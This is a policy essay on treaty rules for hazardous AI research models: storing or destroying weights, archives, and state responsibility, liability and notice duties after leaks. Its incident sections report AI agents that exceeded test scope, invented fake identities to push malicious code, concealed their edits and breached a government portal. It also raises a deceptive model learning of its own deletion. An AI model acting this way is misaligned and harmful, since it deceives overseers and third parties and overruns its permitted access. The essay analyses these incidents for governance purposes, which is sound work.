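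The essay *On model weight preservation* argues for that kind of exception. If a model turned out to have severely dangerous abilities, its developer would have to be able to shut it down fast, and keeping the weights could be "unacceptably reckless" because an outsider might steal them or an AI might smuggle them out. The essay concludes that Anthropic should not honour its commitment in that situation. This seems right for a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands. A split key reduces the conflict, because the developer can keep the encrypted weights and still make them unusable in seconds, as long as it has guarded the key well.

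The welfare case is harder to judge. *Model weight preservation*, another essay on the commitment, calls it a good precedent but finds the direct benefit to models weaker and more philosophically fraught than it first appears. For a treaty, the choice between deletion and storage may matter less for welfare than it seems, since an encrypted file that nobody runs isn't doing anything. An authority that takes model welfare seriously could still prefer sealed storage when the security risk is low.

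Given the finding about replacement, researchers should keep a study's end date and deletion plan on machines that the model organism can't read. A model with access to the laboratory's files might learn that its study ends in deletion, and its makers may have trained it to be deceptive.

### Whether to build a central archive

A laboratory that has finished with a model but wants to keep it could move it to an archive, mainly so that fewer people can reach it. In the earlier illustration, cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from ten to two lowers the yearly risk from about 1% to 0.2%, and the 20-year risk from about 18% to 4%.

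The smallpox repositories are the closest precedent. Only they may hold the live virus, and researchers need WHO's permission for each project. In 2018 WHO approved ten continuing projects after its advisory committee assessed them. An international team inspects each repository every two years, usually after the laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for maintenance, so that inspectors can enter areas that are otherwise hard to visit. WHO publishes the inspection reports with sensitive details removed. An AI archive would be easier to inspect, because stored models don't have to run, so the machines can stay off.

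The arrangement depends on the host's consent. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). A letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026) warned that leaving raised biosafety and biosecurity risks, and noted that WHO helps inspect both repositories. WHO (2026) reports that inspectors still visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May and found nothing that needed immediate correction. They had visited the Russian site the previous November. Inspections can evidently continue after a host withdraws, but one visit doesn't guarantee that the next will go ahead. An AI treaty should require an archive's host to keep admitting inspectors if it leaves the treaty, and to give up its half of each key if it refuses.

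An archive in one building would be a poor place for derivatives of secret frontier models, for the same reason that a single permitted site would be. Developers should seal those derivatives where the parent model is already kept. A shared archive works better for uplift-tuned versions of open models and for model organisms made by small university groups, which often have no secure room.

Archived models can also be released once public models have overtaken them. The authority should first test the model with its safeguards off and compare the result with the fixed level of danger used to decide exemptions. It should also check what people could do with the dataset and script, which may still work on a stronger parent model. Nobody can undo a release made too early, whereas keeping the model a little too long takes some storage and paperwork.

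### A rule for each kind of model

An authority can settle most cases by asking how much a stolen copy would add to what an outsider could already make, and whether anyone still needs this exact file. The defaults below come from applying those questions to the hazard classes, and the periods are suggestions.

| Model | Default on the end date | What the holder may keep | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
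| Borrowed copy of a restricted model | Destroy within 7 days | Results | Inspector watches; lender and treaty body get a signed notice |
| Helpful-only version of a closed frontier model | Destroy unless an approved study still needs it | Hash and declaration | Yearly renewal; inspector watches destruction |
| Uplift-tuned model | Destroy the model and any adapter | Scores; data and script sealed for up to a year | Inspector watches |
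| Model organism or hidden-goal stand-in with a capable closed parent | Seal one encrypted copy at the developer's site | Recipe, under the same seal | Review every two years |
| Model organism or hidden-goal stand-in with a public parent and a harmless or mild trait | Keep or release, with a clear label | Everything | Named owner |
| Safeguard-stripped version of a weak public model | Delete when convenient | Script | Signed statement |
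| Any model involved in an incident | Freeze | Everything, including logs | Investigators decide when to lift the freeze |

Uplift-tuned models get a stricter rule than deceptive ones because their scientific value fades faster. An uplift-tuned model's score measures how far an attacker could get with one parent model in one year, and a new parent model needs a new test. A model that acquired a deceptive trait in realistic training can stay useful to detector research for much longer, and it may be impossible to reproduce.

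By 7 July 2027 the partner destroys its copy of the institute's uplift-tuned model by shredding the drives in its locked room and cutting the power to the machines, which clears the chips' memory. It also destroys the private key that could open the file the courier carried, in case somebody copied the courier's drive on the way. An inspector watches, and the treaty body removes the location from the model's entry. The host then does the same with its own two drives.

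The 40,000 questions and the training script stay encrypted for a year in case anyone disputes the results, with the institute's custodian and the national authority each holding half the key. If nobody has applied to use the questions or script by 30 June 2028, both halves of the key are destroyed. The treaty body keeps the model's hash indefinitely so it can recognise an exact copy if one turns up.

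## Who answers when a research model leaks or acts outside its facility

A hazardous research model can affect other countries if someone copies its file out of the facility, or if it acts on outside computers while researchers are testing it. A stolen file does no harm until someone uses it, but nobody can get it back, and the user may be a stranger in a third country. A model that acts outside its test can do harm at once, but the laboratory can usually switch it off, and its logs record what it did. No AI treaty settles who is responsible in either case, so for now responsibility depends on general international law, which governments developed for cases involving soldiers, ships and factories.

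### Two tests that reached other people's computers

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven AI models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent practises breaking in. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from a single sustained line of activity, so these rates are a poor guide to other tests.

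In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

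The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had planted a fault in these models, and none broke out of a sandbox, because the institute had deliberately left internet access open.

In the other case, OpenAI asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, for figures on Australia's medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then found a way to send instructions to the Medicare statistics portal's server through the portal's public reporting page, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

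The intrusion was minor, but it took a long time for the right people to hear about it. The count below may be off by a day because of the time difference between California and Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the intrusion while reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 84 |
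| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 93 |

OpenAI looked only because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

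### Whose conduct it is

The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Governments never turned its articles into a treaty, but courts and lawyers treat most of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

Under Article 2, a state is responsible when an action or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation that binds it at the time. The state need not have intended harm, unless the obligation makes intention part of the breach. Whether anyone must have suffered damage also depends on the obligation.

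Attribution is simple for a government institute. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as conduct of the state, however junior the official. AISI is covered because it is part of a British government department. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or ignore instructions while acting in their official capacity. If a researcher had opened the internet connection against the institute's rules, Britain would still be responsible.

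The agent's own acts are harder to attribute to the state. The International Law Commission notes that an act of a state must involve some action or omission by a human being, and nobody at the institute told the agent to invent fake identities. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the legal scholar Jaemin Lee considers the question unsettled. He argues that AI systems may become so autonomous that it would be problematic to blame an owner who neither knew of their actions nor controlled them. The post argues instead that the conduct can be attributed, directly or indirectly, under the existing rules. Magdalena Pacholska also finds that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility, though it complicates the responsibility of individuals.

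Lee's critics seem right about the cases so far. People at the institute opened the connection, switched off the filters and ran the test without live monitoring. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, makes the general point in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy starts with the tasks, tools and access that a human gives it.

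Lawyers would still have to decide whether the agent's actions count as the state's. If they treat the agent as the institute's instrument, like a missile that veers off course, the attack on the open-source project is itself the state's act. They could instead attribute only the staff's decisions to the state, which favors the state much more because the injured party has to show that those decisions breached some duty. A treaty could adopt the first approach in one sentence, by providing that whatever a model does during a test counts as the conduct of whoever runs the test.

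A private laboratory's conduct normally counts as the state's only if domestic law gave the laboratory governmental powers, the state instructed it or controlled the specific operation, or the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Government funding alone is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, found that the United States had financed and supported the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but declined to attribute all their abuses to the United States because that would have required proof of effective control over the operations in question. A government grant therefore does not by itself mean that a university group making model organisms is acting for its government.

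Australia's published position on cyber operations, in the Cyber Policy Portal, uses much the same tests. By those tests, the successful intrusion into the government portal's server was not American conduct. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* points out that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered it, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have ordered it either. The failed attack on the volunteer software project is attributable to a state, however, because a government institute ran the test.

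### What the state owed

Once an injured state has attributed the conduct to another state, it must still name the obligation that state broke. This is difficult for the British tests because governments disagree about whether a state violates another's sovereignty merely by entering its computers. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no such separate rule for cyberspace, while France said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state could be a violation. On Britain's view, its institute probably broke no international rule. A treaty duty to keep a model's actions inside the approved test environment would remove this doubt.

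When the laboratory is private, the state answers for breaches of its own duty of care, which lawyers call due diligence. This duty rests on the *Corfu Channel* case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and warned nobody. The court also let Britain rely on inference, since Albania controlled the place where the evidence was. The same approach would help a state harmed by a foreign laboratory's model, because the logs, the access list and the staff are all in another country.

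*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned two privately owned mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The ICJ explained that due diligence requires a state to have suitable rules and to enforce them with some vigilance, over private as well as public operators. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the two countries' river commission before authorising the mills, but that Argentina hadn't proved unlawful pollution. A state can therefore breach a duty to notify even when nobody can prove harm.

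The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change took the same standard further. States must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent significant harm to the climate, and the standard is stringent because the danger is so great. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the opinion means that failing to regulate emissions may itself be a wrongful act attributable to the state. The state is responsible for its own failure to control a company's emissions, not for the emissions themselves.

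These cases concern rivers and the climate, and applying them to AI models is an inference. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states shouldn't knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, but it called this a voluntary norm. An article in the ILA Reporter argues that a state hit by a cyberattack could make a similar claim against the country the attack came from when it can't identify the attacker. That argument would fit a model that attacks from its laboratory's own servers, but it fits a stolen model poorly because the attack may come from a country with no connection to the laboratory.

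A claim against the United States over the portal would be weak on the facts now public. OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion until August, so the US government is very unlikely to have known in June. Australia would have to argue that the United States should have required laboratories to watch agents that can reach the internet. That argument would have been hard to make in early 2026, but each incident makes it easier. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales thinks the precaution was obvious, and told Information Age that the solution can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*).

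A treaty that permits hazardous research also makes the host state's duty of care more precise. A state that has issued a permit knows that the model exists, what it can do and who can reach it, so it can't later plead ignorance. A court could measure the state's care against the permit's conditions on access, monitoring and security levels. The climate opinion suggests that a state would not strengthen its legal position by never asking what its laboratories are doing, because failing to regulate can itself be the breach.

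### Permits and accidents as defences

A permit from a national authority doesn't relieve the state of responsibility. Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, an act can be wrongful under international law even if domestic law allows it. The permit also doesn't make the laboratory's conduct an act of the state. The Commission's commentary requires domestic law to specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, and permitting an activity as part of general regulation isn't enough.

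A permit under the treaty itself would do more, because an institute allowed to hold an uplift-tuned model would not breach the treaty by holding it. Whether losing the model is a breach is a separate question.

The partner's consent gives the lender only a little protection. Under Article 20, a state that consents to an act can't complain of it, within the limits of what it agreed to. In the hypothetical loan of the uplift-tuned model, the partner's government agreed to receive the file, so it can't object to having it. A third country whose hospitals are harmed by a leak never consented, so it could still complain. The partner would be responsible for failing to guard its copy, and the lender might be too if it knew the facility was insecure when it sent the model.

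A state might also plead force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control that made it materially impossible to keep its obligation. Article 23 rules out the plea if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if the state had assumed the risk. A laboratory that builds a deceptive model and gives it a network connection has assumed a risk. AISI would also struggle with the plea, because it has acknowledged that it once judged open internet access an acceptable trade-off and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

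The plea is most plausible when a leading intelligence service steals a model from a laboratory that met every security condition the treaty set. Even then, Article 27 leaves open whether the host state must compensate other countries for material losses. Under a due diligence standard, the host state may owe nothing, because it took proper care. The state that stole the model would be responsible, but the victims may never identify it.

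### What reparation means when the file is gone

The best-known leak of model weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, but about a week after the announcement somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people were already altering the models and running compressed versions on laptops. Two American senators wrote to the company to complain. In July 2023 Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

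A smaller leak followed in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a watermarked copy of an old model, with its weights stored at reduced precision. Mistral had given the customer legitimate access, as Meta had with its researchers, so better security at the developer's own site would not have helped in either case.

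Under the Commission's articles, a responsible state must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation takes three forms. Restitution restores the situation that existed before the act, compensation covers losses that can be valued in money, and satisfaction addresses any remaining injury, usually through an acknowledgement or apology.

Restitution, such as returning a seized ship, is not due where it is materially impossible, as it nearly always is for a leaked model. A state can order its own laboratory to delete the model and ask websites to remove copies, but it can't erase copies that strangers have saved on their own drives. More can be repaired when a model has only acted outside its test. AISI worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted.

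The wording of the treaty also determines how long a breach lasts. Article 14 distinguishes an act that is over at once, even if its effects continue, from a breach that goes on for as long as the forbidden event does. If the treaty forbids a state to let weights leave a permitted site, the breach happens when somebody copies them out. If it instead obliges the state to prevent unauthorised copies from existing, the breach may never end. The first wording is better, because a state that can never return to compliance has little reason to cooperate. It also excludes leaks that happened before any AI treaty existed, such as LLaMA's, since a state isn't bound by an obligation before it takes effect.

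Compensation then depends on proving causation, which gets harder with each step between the laboratory and the harm. Suppose a criminal uses a leaked model to write malicious software. The victim's government must show that the model came from that laboratory, that the host state's carelessness allowed the leak, and that the criminal couldn't have done the same with something else. The lineage tests described earlier may establish the first point. The third requirement would defeat most claims over a model with a public parent, and after July 2023 it would have defeated most claims over LLaMA.

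When a model acts directly, causation is much simpler, but the losses may be small and of an unusual kind. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, asks what OpenAI owed the people left to deal with the break-in. In Australia the loss was mostly officials' time. Australia also contributed to the delay, because its agency left the warning unread for almost 36 hours. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the Prime Minister wanted investigators to examine why government systems hadn't detected the intrusion. Under the Commission's articles, an injured state's own negligence can reduce what it recovers.

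Kwon apologized to Australia at the start of his evidence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The apology came from a company, so it was not satisfaction in the legal sense, which one state gives another.

### Paying without proof of fault

The 1972 Space Liability Convention avoids most of these arguments. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable and must pay even if it was careful. A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for the launch or lets others launch from its territory, so governments are also liable for private launches. If two states launch together, the victim can claim the whole sum from either. A launching state escapes liability only to the extent that the claimant caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence.

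States have hardly used the convention. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. It claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981.

The same rule for AI would make a state answer for its private laboratories without any argument about attribution or due care, and would make lender and borrower jointly liable for a shared model. It would also give states a reason to keep improving after they have met the minimum standard. Take the earlier illustration, in which ten people who can copy a model create a yearly leak risk of about 1%, and suppose that a leak would do $500 million of damage. The expected cost is:

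0.01 × $500 million = $5 million a year

Cutting the list to two people lowers the risk to about 0.2% and the expected cost to $1 million. A state under strict liability would gain by paying up to $4 million a year for that change, but a state under due diligence gains nothing from it if a list of ten people already counts as reasonable care.

The comparison with satellites has weak points. People can usually see where a satellite fell and whose it was, but a leaked model may cause harm years later, with nothing to show whose model it was. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The space convention covers death, injury and damage to property, so leaking a few non-public statistics might not qualify. Unlimited liability could also discourage the research that a treaty is meant to protect. Small countries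 might refuse to host any hazardous study, leaving all the work to two or three rich ones.

Lawyers are having the same debate about companies under domestic law. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah says some people would hold developers strictly liable for an agent that breaks out, while others would first ask whether the developer had been negligent. Criminal law is less promising. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thinks prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness. The Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that an agent can't have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it did. Calo expects civil claims to become easier because, now that such incidents have begun to happen, it "shouldn't be so hard" to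 prove they are foreseeable.

Strict liability seems justified for helpful-only and uplift-tuned versions of closed frontier models, and for any hazardous model that acts on outside systems during a test. In these cases the laboratory has created a danger that nobody else could have, or it holds the only evidence. Due diligence is enough for model organisms built from public models. States would probably accept strict liability more readily if each claim were capped.

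### The leak that exposed a weapons programme

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the United States raised the outbreak with Moscow as a possible breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspectors, and although a member can complain to the UN Security Council, the Soviet Union had a veto there.

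President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was the cause. That year a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died along the same line much further out. The security service had taken the hospital's records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples from the autopsies. The samples showed that people had inhaled the spores, which contaminated meat could not explain.

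The Soviet government had both the accident and the programme to hide. An honest warning about airborne spores would have come close to admitting that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention it had helped to write. The meat story kept the programme secret but misled doctors and the public about the cause.

A government could also be tempted to stay silent about a leaked model. Suppose a helpful-only model turns up on a criminal server, and a lineage test ties it to a secret parent model that only one company holds. If the treaty body has no matching declaration, the leak exposes an undeclared model as well as poor security. A government that expects this may say nothing and hope that nobody finds the file.

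Drafters can weaken that temptation by separating the two offences. A state that reports a leak within the deadline could face a much lighter penalty for having failed to declare the model. The penalty shouldn't disappear, or states could keep models secret and confess only when one leaked. It should rise steeply if somebody else finds the leak first.

### Duties a treaty could add

Prompt notice is the most valuable duty and the easiest to perform. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, governments quickly agreed to a convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents with effects across borders. An AI version would require notice once a laboratory has good reason to suspect a leak or an out-of-scope action, even if it does not yet fully understand what happened. OpenAI waited 30 days because it wanted more of the facts, and Kwon told the inquiry that the company had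 learned it is better to inform people even with partial information. After OpenAI began monitoring training runs in real time, it alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A 48-hour limit for a first notice therefore looks reasonable.

Existing law covers few of these incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control mainly when someone has died or been injured, so it usually wouldn't cover the portal intrusion or a theft that injured no one. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would support.

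Each state should also name an office that can receive these notices at all hours. The laboratory's own government should pass on the warning, because a company may not know whom to call. The US-China incident channel could carry such messages between those two countries. The treaty also needs a rule on confidentiality. According to Information Age, Australian officials wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. That is sensible while engineers are fixing a vulnerability, but the treaty should set a date after which either side may publish.

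A second duty would be to share evidence about the model. If doctors had known which strain escaped at Sverdlovsk, and how, they could have chosen better treatments and given better warnings. When a model leaks, the laboratory should give the treaty body the file's hash, the name of the model it was built from, any planted trigger, and a set of test prompts with typical answers, so that anyone can check a suspicious file. It shouldn't send the weights or the training recipe to every member state, because that would repeat the leak. Investigators from an affected country can instead run the model on the host's machines. If the model acted outside its test, they also need the logs, including every account and false identity it created.

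Lenders could help trace leaks by marking each copy they send, as Mistral did with the file that leaked. Marking changes a file's hash, so the declaration would need a separate entry for each recipient's copy.

Besides handing over information, a laboratory that finds one incident should have to search its old runs for others, since nobody else can. This is expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said the week before the October hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, using around 7,000 chips. A university couldn't pay for a search that size, but it would have far fewer records, and a national institute could lend it the computers. If a biology model leaks, the laboratory should also have to tell health authorities which diseases to watch for.

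Compensation should come in two parts. The state where the laboratory works would repay the direct costs of the response, such as investigators' hours and repairs, up to a fixed amount and without any finding of fault. That would have covered most of what Australia lost, and both sides could settle the claim with invoices. Larger claims would go to an arbitrator under the strict or due diligence standard, depending on the model. For leaks that nobody can trace to a laboratory, members could pay into a common fund, much as oil importers pay into the funds that compensate victims of tanker spills. It would be safer to base contributions on the size of each country's AI industry than on the hazardous models it has declared, because a levy on declarations gives states a reason to declare less.
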